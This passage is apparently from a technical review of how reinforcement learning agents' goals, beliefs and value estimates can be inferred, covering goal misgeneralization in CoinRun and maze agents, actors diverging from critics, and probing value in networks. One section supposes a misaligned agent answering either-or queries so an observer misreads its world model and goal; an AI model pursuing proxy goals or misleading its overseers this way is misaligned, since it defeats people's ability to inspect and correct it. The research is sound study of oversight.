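The potential Φ is a number attached to each state. Let it equal the cell number, except that cell 5 has a potential of 0 because the episode ends there. The step from cell 3 to cell 4 now earns 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6, and the step into cell 5 earns 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 4 = 6. The value of going right from cell 3 falls from 9 to

Q(3, right) = 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6

Going left earns 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2, and the three steps back to the end earn 0.7, 0.6 and 6. The value of going left falls from 7.29 to

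Q(3, left) = −1.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 × 0.6 + 0.729 × 6 = 4.29

Both values have dropped by 3, the potential of cell 3, so the agent still goes right. The same happens in every state. The potential of each later cell is added to the return when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and the discount makes the two terms cancel. Only −Φ of the starting cell remains, and that is the same for every action. The terms cancel in any layout, so rearranging the cells would not reveal a difference in the best choice either, provided the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends.

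The state values in cells 1 to 4 do change, from 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 to 6.29, 6.1, 6 and 6. Someone who assumed that the goal lay near the highest value would now look for it at the wrong end of the corridor. The extra reward can be detected from the values but not from the choices, though knowing about it would not help anyone predict the agent's behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues draw on work by Amin and Singh to separate this ambiguity from a more serious one. Rewards that differ only by scaling or shaping always make the same behaviour best. The more serious ambiguity is between rewards that make the same behaviour best in every situation observed so far, but different behaviour best elsewhere. If the coin is always in cell 5, an agent rewarded for reaching the coin should take the same steps as one rewarded for reaching cell 5. If someone puts the coin in cell 1 and starts the agent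 in cell 3, the first agent should move toward cell 1 and the second toward cell 5.

Goal misgeneralization can arise when rewards differ only in untested situations, and this is the ambiguity that matters for safety. Premise 2 is therefore true, but some of the ambiguity that choices leave is harmless, and observing the agent in a well-chosen new situation can resolve the rest.

### Testing whether an agent has a goal

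An agent that fails in a new situation may be heading competently for the wrong place, or it may simply be lost. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues use a test known as agents and devices. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of states and actions from one run. One is that an agent with some goal R produced it, and the other is that a device d, meaning a fixed rule without a goal, did:

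p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over the possible goals

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over the possible devices

Here η is the weight given to each goal or device in advance. If agents and devices start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

Suppose that the only possible goals in the corridor are its two ends, with a weight of ½ each, and that agents always take the shortest route. A walk from cell 3 to cell 5 then has p_agt = 0.5. Let a device be any table that assigns left or right to cells 1 to 4. Four of the 16 possible tables produce the walk, so p_dev = 0.25 and the probability of an agent is 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67. A walk from cell 2 to cell 5 would raise this probability to 0.8. These results depend on what counts as a device. If the only devices were "always left" and "always right", the probability would be 0.5 for either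 walk.

Langosco and colleagues applied the test to four behaviours on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals included every accessible square, and a device could detect only the type of cell in front of it. In the results, a smaller −log p means a more probable trajectory.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
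| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

They define goal misgeneralization as occurring when the agent gets low reward in the new environment and p_agt > p_dev on average. The second behaviour meets this definition, but the third does not. To infer which goal the agent has, they weight each candidate goal R by p(τ | R) η(R).

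The test needs no access to the network. However, Langosco and colleagues constructed these behaviours to fit the categories instead of taking them from trained agents. They also acknowledge that useful weights for possible goals are hard to specify and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in complex environments. The test also cannot identify a goal missing from the list.

### Predicting preferences from choices

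A much larger experiment provides the strongest evidence that choices can reveal goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained copies of them on a second object, which produced 96 more agents.

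Each maze in the test contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first. Some of the 24 objects had a colour or shape that none of these agents had seen. Each agent completed 100 runs for each of the 276 possible pairs, or 27,600 runs in total.

If an agent's preferences are coherent, a single score for each object should predict its choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score B − score A))

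If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the agent should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time. If B's score is also 1 higher than C's, the agent should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. Training did not require this pattern, because each training maze had only one goal object. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The object with the higher score was chosen more often in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

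This is a strong result, although it took a great many tests. The scores came from the same agent's choices in the same kind of maze, so it is less clear how well they would predict behaviour in a different task. The accuracy figure also counts a prediction as correct whether the agent chose the favourite in 51 or 99 runs out of 100.

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. In Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments, however, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Both sets of agents used convolutional networks, so the type of network alone does not determine which feature an agent will follow.

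Agents also kept their early goals. After training on a second object, they still valued the colour and shape of the first, even when the second object had neither. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second object's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. In its simplest form, every colour and shape has a hidden value, and an object is worth the sum of its two. Training on an object raises both values equally until their sum reaches a fixed target. Suppose that the target is 4 and all values start at 0. Training on a red cross gives red 2 and cross 2. A black cross is then already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 to each of its features:

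| Training | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Red keeps its value after the second stage, cross becomes stronger, and black ends up weaker than if the agent had trained only on the black cross. Reversing the order changes the outcome.

In the full model, the network can also learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. The model has ten hidden values per agent, compared with 4.8 million weights in each agent's network. It also has 57 settings shared by all 298 agents in the larger dataset, which includes agents trained with a distracting object in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A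 version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to account for little of the overall variation.

The experiment covered one algorithm, one type of network and one kind of task, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. It also inferred the agents' preferences from their choices, so it does not show whether examining the agents' critics would have revealed the same preferences with fewer tests.

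### Beliefs behind a choice

An agent that walks right from cell 3 may be seeking cell 5 and know the way, or it may be seeking cell 1 with a world model in which left and right are reversed. Its choice depends on both its goal and its beliefs, which are probabilities that follow from its world model. To infer the beliefs from the choice, an observer has to assume something about the goal.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an observer sees an agent's decisions, the circumstances and the outcome the agent is trying to maximise. They also assume that the agent takes the best action according to its world model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. Even with these generous assumptions, the observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment.

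In their example, a medical AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart. In the new environment, every patient also takes a drug that ensures good blood pressure. The system could have either of two world models, A and B. Each cell below gives the outcomes of treatments 0 and 1, in that order, where 1 means a good outcome.

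| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | Poor | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | Poor | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | Good | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | Poor | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit the training data perfectly. The system would choose treatment 1 for patients on the drug with model A and treatment 0 with model B. The models differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, because the training data never showed how these patients fare with good blood pressure.

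The observer can still calculate limits on treatment 1's advantage. Treatment 1 works for types 1 and 4, so its average with the drug must be between 0.4 and 1, depending on the other three types. Treatment 0 works for type 4 but not type 1, so its average must be between 0.2 and 0.8. The advantage of treatment 1 could therefore be anything from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the whole range were above or below zero, it would settle the choice. Observations from additional environments can narrow the range.

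Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits disappear if the agent learns that the environment has changed but not how. The observer then cannot rule out any decision, whatever the training data were. The observer also cannot tell from behaviour whether an agent believes that its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have had the same expected outcome as a member of another group. If a group's average outcome is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent may believe that the group's members would have done up to 0.7 worse or 0.3 better on average in the other group. The observer can narrow down beliefs about harm further, because the success rates of two treatments limit how many people can do worse under one than under the other.

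An agent with a proxy goal is harder to predict because the observer no longer sees what it is maximising. Suppose an outcome that is good by the official measure is also good by the agent's own measure at least 90 per cent of the time. The advantage of treatment 1 in the medical example could then be as low as −0.64, instead of −0.4. Without any assumption about how the two measures are related, it could be as low as −1, so the data would not constrain it.

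### World models implied by a policy

An agent that can carry out many different instructions reveals more about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that the policy of a sufficiently general agent determines an approximate world model. Part of the agent's input is a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

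The proof uses either-or queries. To find out how often action a leads from state s to state s′, the observer gives the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to try the action n times, returning to s after each attempt. One is met if the agent lands in s′ at most r times, and the other if it lands there more than r times. The agent's actions show which goal it is pursuing.

Suppose that n is 10 and the true probability is 0.7. With r = 6, an optimal agent chooses "more than 6", because the chance of 6 or fewer is only 0.35. With r = 7, it chooses "at most 7", which has a probability of 0.62. A switch at this point tells the observer that the transition probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. Longer sequences give a more precise estimate. For any agent that meets the conditions, the error is at most

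√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. If P = 0.5 and n = 51, this comes to 0.1 for an optimal agent and 0.14 for one with δ = 0.5. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the condition, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the transitions with a low average error.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work, so its policy places no useful limits on the probabilities. The main theorem assumes that the agent can observe the full state of the environment. It shows that the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent plans with it, so it does not establish premise 3 (that the estimate someone reads out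 is the one that produces the choice).

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether real agents are competent enough for this theorem. They consider policies that depend only on the current state and the goal, and prove that, for any fixed standard, an imperfect policy of this kind will fall below it on some sufficiently long goal. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to goals up to a fixed length n, but it means that the theorem's competence condition becomes harder to meet as n grows.

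Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, with goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. The agent chooses between landing in s′ exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times. If it passes the test, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.5, n = 100 and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.008, compared with 0.07 from the earlier bound. However, the test checks the agent's answers against the true probability, so the observer must already know that probability or have a good estimate of it. The method is therefore better suited to checking an agent in a well-understood test environment than to learning about an environment that only the agent understands.

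Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly at some goals, there is always a different world model under which the same policy would look competent at them. The policy alone does not show whether the agent is acting sensibly on a false model or planning badly with an accurate one. But the guaranteed difference between the two models can be small. If the agent falls 50 per cent short of the best possible on ten-step goals that an optimal agent always achieves, and the standard for competence allows a 10 per cent shortfall, at least one transition probability must differ by more than about 0.02.

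Lu and colleagues also tried the method in a maze with 625 states. The agent took near-optimal routes when a key and a door were at transitions that had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed it. Since they built this agent to plan with its own world model, errors in the model could directly affect its route. A trained policy might not work that way.

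These approaches need different information to begin with:

| Approach | What the observer must know | What the agent must do | What the observer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The transitions | Act well for its own goal | The reward, with some ambiguity |
| Bellot and colleagues | The objective and the results of decisions in training | Choose the best action under a model that is accurate in training | Limits on its choices in a new environment |
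| Richens and colleagues | The goals given to the agent | Perform well on all goals up to a certain length | Approximate probabilities for all transitions |
| Lu and colleagues | The goals and the true probability of one transition | Perform well on goals that isolate this transition | How accurately its behaviour reflects that probability |

Richens and colleagues infer the environment from a known goal, the reverse of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a known environment. A misaligned agent can therefore give misleading answers to the either-or queries. Suppose the true probability of reaching s′ is 0.7, but the agent has learned to value s′ for its own sake, much as the agent in the key maze collected keys it did not need. It might keep choosing "more than r" until r reaches 9. The observer would then conclude that the agent expects to reach s′ about nine times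 in ten, when it actually has an accurate model and an unwanted goal.

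## CoinRun: an actor and a critic that follow different goals

Premise 3, that the estimate someone reads out is the one that produces the choice, could fail for an agent trained with PPO, which chooses its actions without using its critic. Researchers have checked whether it fails in the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past buzzsaws, moving enemies and pits of lava, and earns a reward only for touching a coin. The game generates a new layout for every level, but the standard version always puts the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

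The coin is the game's only reward, so the critic's output is easy to interpret. When the output is scaled so that the coin is worth 1, it estimates the probability that the agent will reach the coin, reduced slightly for the time this takes.

### Objects that raise and lower the estimate

In 2020, a group of interpretability researchers studied a CoinRun agent through its critic. They had trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps, and it failed roughly one level in 200. The network takes a single 64 by 64 pixel image as input and has no memory. Its final layer has ten outputs, one for the value and nine for the possible actions, all of which share every earlier layer.

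The group divided the value estimate among the activations of a hidden layer near the middle of the network. If a is the list of activations and F is the part of the network that turns them into a value, the credit for activation i is

credit(i) = a(i) × the average of ∂F/∂a(i) at the point αa, as α runs from 0 to 1

The method increases all the activations together from zero to their actual values and adds up what each one contributes along the way. These credits sum to F(a) − F(0), so they account for the whole estimate except the baseline, F(0). The researchers then grouped activations that tended to receive credit together. Many of the groups matched objects in the game, such as buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left.

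These groups explained some errors in the estimate. At one point it jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the coin feature had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, beside a wall. At another it dropped from 94 to 85 per cent because the buzzsaw feature had responded to the agent's own grey-blue figure, crouching against a mottled background. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

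To test the features, the group edited the weights to stop a given feature from reaching the next layer, then ran each edited network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels each network failed, by cause.

| Cause of failure | Original | Without the buzzsaw feature | Without the feature for enemies moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37 | 12.76 | 0.36 |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16 | 0.16 | 4.69 |
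| Enemy moving right | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Several causes or other | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Each edit mostly did what the researchers had predicted, but it did not blind the agent completely. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of buzzsaws, so it must have had other ways of detecting them.

This is good evidence that the features are real and that the actor depends on them, even though the group found them through the value output. It isn't evidence that the actor depends on the value estimate, because the edited layer feeds both outputs. The edits could have removed the actor's information about buzzsaws without the critic playing any part. They also don't show which goal the agent follows, since dodging buzzsaws is equally useful whether it seeks the coin or the right-hand end of the level. The group did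 not try removing the coin feature. On ordinary levels that might have changed little, since an agent that runs to the end will touch the coin anyway.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their own PPO agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them with the coin in a random accessible spot. The agents still handled the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The team also tested the 2020 network on levels with moved coins, and it did the same. Attribution had credited the coin with contributing to that network's value estimate, but the agent was not looking for coins.

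The coin may have influenced the agents slightly. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and their agents missed it a little less often than that.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that explains why such levels must not be too rare. Suppose the return from a level always lies between 0 and 1, and only a share α of training levels separates the intended goal from the proxy. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If α is 0.02 and training stops 0.02 short of the best average return, the resulting policy may pursue the proxy.

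The 2 per cent figure is particular to CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simplified mazes in which a mouse has to find cheese. When the cheese was usually in one corner, the agent learned to seek it under ordinary training only if it was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of levels. When the cheese was usually on a dish, placing them apart in 1 per cent of levels was enough. They also tried choosing training levels in which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked with the cheese elsewhere in 1 per cent of levels. The method did worse in a game with keys and chests when it estimated the best possible return from the agent's own past results.

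These mazes are based on ones that Langosco and colleagues had used to show that the failure also occurs outside CoinRun. Their mouse learned to go to the upper right corner, where the cheese had always been. Varying the cheese's position within a region around that corner helped, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In the maze with keys and chests, the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach keys it had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

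The preference for colour over shape in the yellow-line maze, which appeared in 89 per cent of 102 tests, may have been partly due to chance. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports on more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of this maze. The agents learned to detect the object through one colour channel of the image. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed could change the preference.

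### Where the critic and the actor part ways

To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its average output over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The average was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. So the critic had also failed to learn to value the coin, and on this evidence its error was the same as the actor's.

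An agent heading for "the end of the level" might still be trying either to reach the wall or just to move right. A solid wall would stop it in both cases, so the team made the wall permeable to tell the two goals apart. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and was lower after the agent had gone through. The actor kept moving right, and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

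| Goal | When the coin has moved | When the end wall is permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the wall | Runs past the coin | Stays at the wall or comes back to it |
| Move right | Runs past the coin | Goes through and keeps going |

The actor's behaviour fits the last row, while Langosco and colleagues think the critic's estimates fit the row above it. They argue that an actor that agreed with the critic would stay at the wall or return after passing through.

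The first half of that argument is weaker than it looks. In the five-cell corridor, V is highest in cell 4, but the agent rightly leaves it for cell 5, where V is 0, because that step earns the reward. A peak just before the wall might likewise mean that the critic expects a reward for the next step to the right, as would have been normal in training, in which case going through the wall would be consistent with the critic.

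A better test of whether the actor follows the critic is whether the agent turns back after passing through the wall. Suppose that the critic's estimate is 9 beside the wall and 6 beyond it, and that the agent has passed through without any reward. With the discount of 0.999 used in these experiments, the critic's estimates would make a step back worth about 0.999 × 9 = 8.99, so an agent that chose by them would turn back. The agent in the experiments kept going. The images from beyond the wall were unlike anything in training, so the lower estimates there may reflect error more than a goal. But an actor that followed the critic would have turned back even if the estimates were wrong, so premise 3 fails for this agent.

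Someone who examined this critic before releasing the agent would have learned correctly that the coin hardly mattered, but would have mistaken the agent's proxy goal for reaching the wall instead of moving right. The mistake would not have mattered on levels with a solid wall, because an agent with either goal runs past the coin. On levels with a permeable wall, they would have expected the agent to stop at the wall and been wrong every time.

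The comparison of 950 images worked because it included views of the end of a level without a coin and views of a coin elsewhere. Someone who suspects a problem with the coin enough to prepare such images can usually find it without the critic, by running the agent on the same levels and watching it miss the coin. Reading the critic is still useful when people would rather not let the agent act, which would matter more for a robot than for a platform game.

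### Why ordinary levels hide the difference

The 2020 group had examined a similar agent closely and had not found that it ignored the coin. Their levels gave them little chance to, because the coin and the wall always appeared together. Take two simple critics with a coin detector c and a wall detector w, each of which is 1 when its object is in view and 0 otherwise:

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
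| Formula for V | 0.5 + 0.2c + 0.2w | 0.5 + 0.4cw |
| V with the coin beside the wall | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Credit for the coin | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Credit for the wall | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| V with the coin alone | 0.7 | 0.5 |

In critic B, the slope for the coin is 0.4α when both detectors are at level α, which averages 0.2. The two critics therefore give the same values and credits on every ordinary level. Moving the coin into the middle raises critic A's estimate by 0.2 but does not change critic B's.

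The 2020 group also noticed that some objects were credited with the wrong sign, and suspected that correlated objects were the reason. If the estimate should rise by 2 points at the end of a level, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate, so training doesn't favor one over the other.

If the critic used only the wall detector, attribution should show that the coin contributed nothing to its estimate. But this assumes that the detectors respond to what their labels suggest, and the researchers chose the labels by looking at images from ordinary levels. In those images, a feature that responds to a yellow curve beside a vertical edge would look just like a coin detector. The false coin that raised the estimate to 98 per cent was also next to a wall, so it doesn't rule out such a feature.

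The researchers who ran the moved-coin experiments also applied the 2020 tools to their modified levels, and found that the coin generally received no positive credit. No single feature detected coins regardless of their surroundings. Some features mixed coins with buzzsaws, and others mixed them with coloured ground. These results appear to confirm that the original coin feature depended on context, but a member of the 2020 group pointed out several problems with that interpretation.

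CoinRun has two versions. The 2020 group had trained its network on the original, which shows the agent's speed as two shaded squares in the top left of the image. The modified levels came from a later version without the squares, so the coin's position was not the only unfamiliar thing about the images. The team had also worked out the feature groups afresh on the modified levels. A coin feature that still received a little credit could have dropped out of the list simply because other features were now more important. It would have been better to keep the groups from ordinary levels and measure their credit on the modified ones.

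Even then, credit could fall for two reasons. The detector might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers might give its response less weight. Critic B is an example of the second, since its coin detector works perfectly but has no effect without the wall. These objections don't apply to the tests with the 950 images or the permeable wall, because Langosco and colleagues used agents they had trained on the later version and measured the estimate itself instead of dividing it up. Their attribution maps of individual pixels highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but they warn that the coin could still matter somewhat.

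### Why an actor and a critic learn different things

The actor and critic in this experiment can disagree, even though they shared most of their layers and learned from the same episodes, because their tasks differ. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from Ninja, another game in which the goal is always to the right. Two levels open with equivalent scenes, and the correct move is the same in both. A PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.999, the opening scenes are worth about 9.76 and 9.51.

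The two scenes don't differ in anything that matters to the choice of action. To value both correctly, the critic has to recognise which level each scene comes from, and the easiest clue may be the background colour. The critic that Raileanu and Fergus examined did give the shorter level a higher value. An explanation of its estimate could point to a black background, which has no effect on how well the agent will do and need not affect the policy.

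The 2020 group saw something similar in a CoinRun agent trained on only 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and its features concentrated on irrelevant background objects.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) also describes the difference theoretically, using the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor only needs to know whether to accept or reject the current part. Every part brings a reward, so the return also depends on how many parts are left, and the critic has to keep track of that.

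Garcin and colleagues then gave the actor and critic separate networks and measured the information in each network's internal representation. These are their figures for PPO on a set of games that includes CoinRun, as changes from a shared representation:

| Information in the representation | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
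| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic specialises in the level and how the game unfolds, and the actor in what its actions do. Both hold more information about value than a shared representation does, so a policy network may encode a good deal about how well things are going, even without access to the critic. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic still influences the actor during training, because it affects which experiences the agent collects and can bias the policy's updates.

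This gives a general reason to expect the actor and critic to disagree, though it doesn't predict which proxy each will adopt. An actor that has only earned rewards by going right can keep going right without identifying where the reward is. A critic has to tell states near the reward from states far away, and a large wall is a convenient landmark.

### How far the result extends

Two other groups have reproduced the actor's failure. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a PPO agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A program that pressed right, sometimes jumped, and used no input from the screen got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, which may explain the difference. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

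They also tested a proprietary method from Aligned AI, a company where two of them worked. The method constructs two reward functions that both fit the training levels and shows a person one high-scoring image for each. After someone picked the right reward function, an agent trained on it got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. This method also needed images of levels with moved coins to offer the choice, although it received no rewards from them.

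*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) let a PPO agent hand control to an expert whenever its action probabilities showed high uncertainty. The agent rarely asked for help when it encountered a coin in the middle of a level. It made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better, presumably because some of those requests came earlier.

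Trinh and colleagues then trained a second program to call the expert when it should take over. When the program received the screen as input, it called the expert in 11.4 per cent of steps with a coin present and never without one. When it received the agent's internal features from the layer just before the output, it called the expert in 6.1 per cent of steps with a coin and 13.4 per cent without, having learned to call it near ledges instead. They suggest that the agent does not represent the coin at all. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a program finding another strategy, and it applies only to one late layer. The features from 2020 came from an earlier layer, and some of them responded to coins.

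An agent can represent the intended goal and still pursue something else. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of the maze agents, trained with the cheese in the top-right five-by-five region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. Several of the network's channels tracked the cheese's position throughout the maze, so someone who found them might have concluded that the agent was pursuing the cheese.

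Neither replication of CoinRun compared the actor with the critic, so the evidence that the two disagree comes from one team's agents, one algorithm and one game. A Q-learning agent could not have this disagreement because it chooses actions using its value estimates. If it mistakenly valued the wall instead of the coin, it would go to the wall. It is still unknown how often the disagreement happens in actor-critic agents.

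Newer work on critics has not settled the question. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, and studied its critic by changing one thing in a scene at a time. This avoids the problem with coins and walls, as long as the researcher thinks of the right change. An agent in Crafter needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 scenes in which the agent was about to collect one and removed the diamond, the pickaxe or both. The critic gave the highest value to the scene with both in 95.61 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for a random ranking of the four versions. A critic that merely associated diamonds with reward would not have lowered its estimate when the pickaxe was removed.

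They propose using such tests to find unsafe shortcuts before these affect behaviour. This works only if the actor shares the critic's shortcuts, which they did not test, but their data contain one hint. The agent walked into lava in 69 per cent of episodes because lava ends the episode without a penalty, whereas running out of food or water costs 0.1 for every point of health lost. Even a point that the agent regains ten steps later leaves a small loss, −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ = −0.01. Just before the agent entered the lava, the critic's estimate was negative in 71.84 per cent of cases, so it also favoured ending the episode. In the remaining 28 per cent, the critic rated continuing at least as highly as entering the lava. These cases could be noise or real disagreement, because most late-game estimates are close to zero, where a small error can change the sign.

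## Does the policy contain a value estimate of its own?

The actor's choices in CoinRun did not follow its critic's estimates, so explaining what drives such an agent requires looking inside the policy network. A language model trained with GRPO has no critic. But a policy may compute a value estimate of its own, and that estimate could produce its choices, as premise 3 requires.

### What a policy implies about value

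There is a theoretical reason to expect such an estimate. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random, and a number called the temperature, τ, sets the size of the bonus. Under the best policy, the probability of each action depends on its Q-value:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) / τ) / Z(s)

Here Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q(s, a) / τ) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

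log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where V(s) = τ log Z(s). This V is the "soft" value of the state, which includes the bonuses still to come. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, give this relation as a motive for looking for value inside language models. Their intuition is that a capable policy resembles the ideal one, so it may represent something like the ideal policy's values.

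The relation fixes the differences between actions but leaves V open. Suppose the soft Q-values in cell 3 of the corridor are 9 for going right and 7.29 for going left, and τ is 1. Then V is 9.17, and the agent goes right with a probability of 0.85. To work backwards from the probabilities, subtract the equation for left from the equation for right, which removes V:

log π(right|s) − log π(left|s) = (Q(s, right) − Q(s, left)) / τ

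Someone who knows τ can conclude that going right is worth 1.71 more than going left. But adding the same number to V and both Q-values, as potential-based shaping does, would leave the probabilities unchanged.

Seeing the policy in every state would not reveal V, because every choice of V fits the policy under a different reward. An investigator can pick any number for V in each state (with 0 where the episode ends), calculate Q as V + τ log π, and calculate the reward as Q(s, a) minus the discounted average V of the next state. The policy is optimal for that reward.

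If the investigator knows the reward, they can measure a state's value by running the policy from that state many times and averaging the returns. The network itself doesn't need to calculate this average, because the differences between actions are enough for choosing one.

In practice, actors still carry information about value, and Garcin and colleagues studied why they carry more of it when the critic has a separate network. The actor extracted about the same share of the value information in its input as it did when the two shared a network, but the input contained more of it because the critic had influenced which situations the agent visited. A probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activations, could therefore find more value information in a policy that was no better at estimating value.

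### Probing a Pong player

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues searched for a value estimate in agents that play the video game Pong. They trained the agents with PPO and mostly studied one whose policy and critic were separate networks.

They first tried a probe that needs no labels. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss. If f(s) is the value of a position to one player, and f(s′) is the value of the same position seen from the other side, the two should add up to zero. Training therefore minimised

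L = (f(s) + f(s′))² + α [(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²]

The part before α penalises pairs that do not cancel out. The part in square brackets penalises values close to 0, because otherwise a probe that always output 0 would score perfectly.

In the late layers of the critic, this probe found a direction that behaved like value with at least some versions of the bracketed part. In the policy network, it instead found which side the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching. Dumas and colleagues then trained a probe with the critic's outputs as labels, which did find value in the policy network.

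The loss may explain why the unlabelled probe settled on the ball. The side the ball is on also flips when the players swap places, so a probe that tracks it, with an output of 1 for one player and −1 for the other, has a loss of 0. True values of 0.3 and −0.3 would also cancel out, but the bracketed part would be 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. The loss favours any feature that is always clearly on one side over a value that is often close to even. Changing α made little difference in the experiments.

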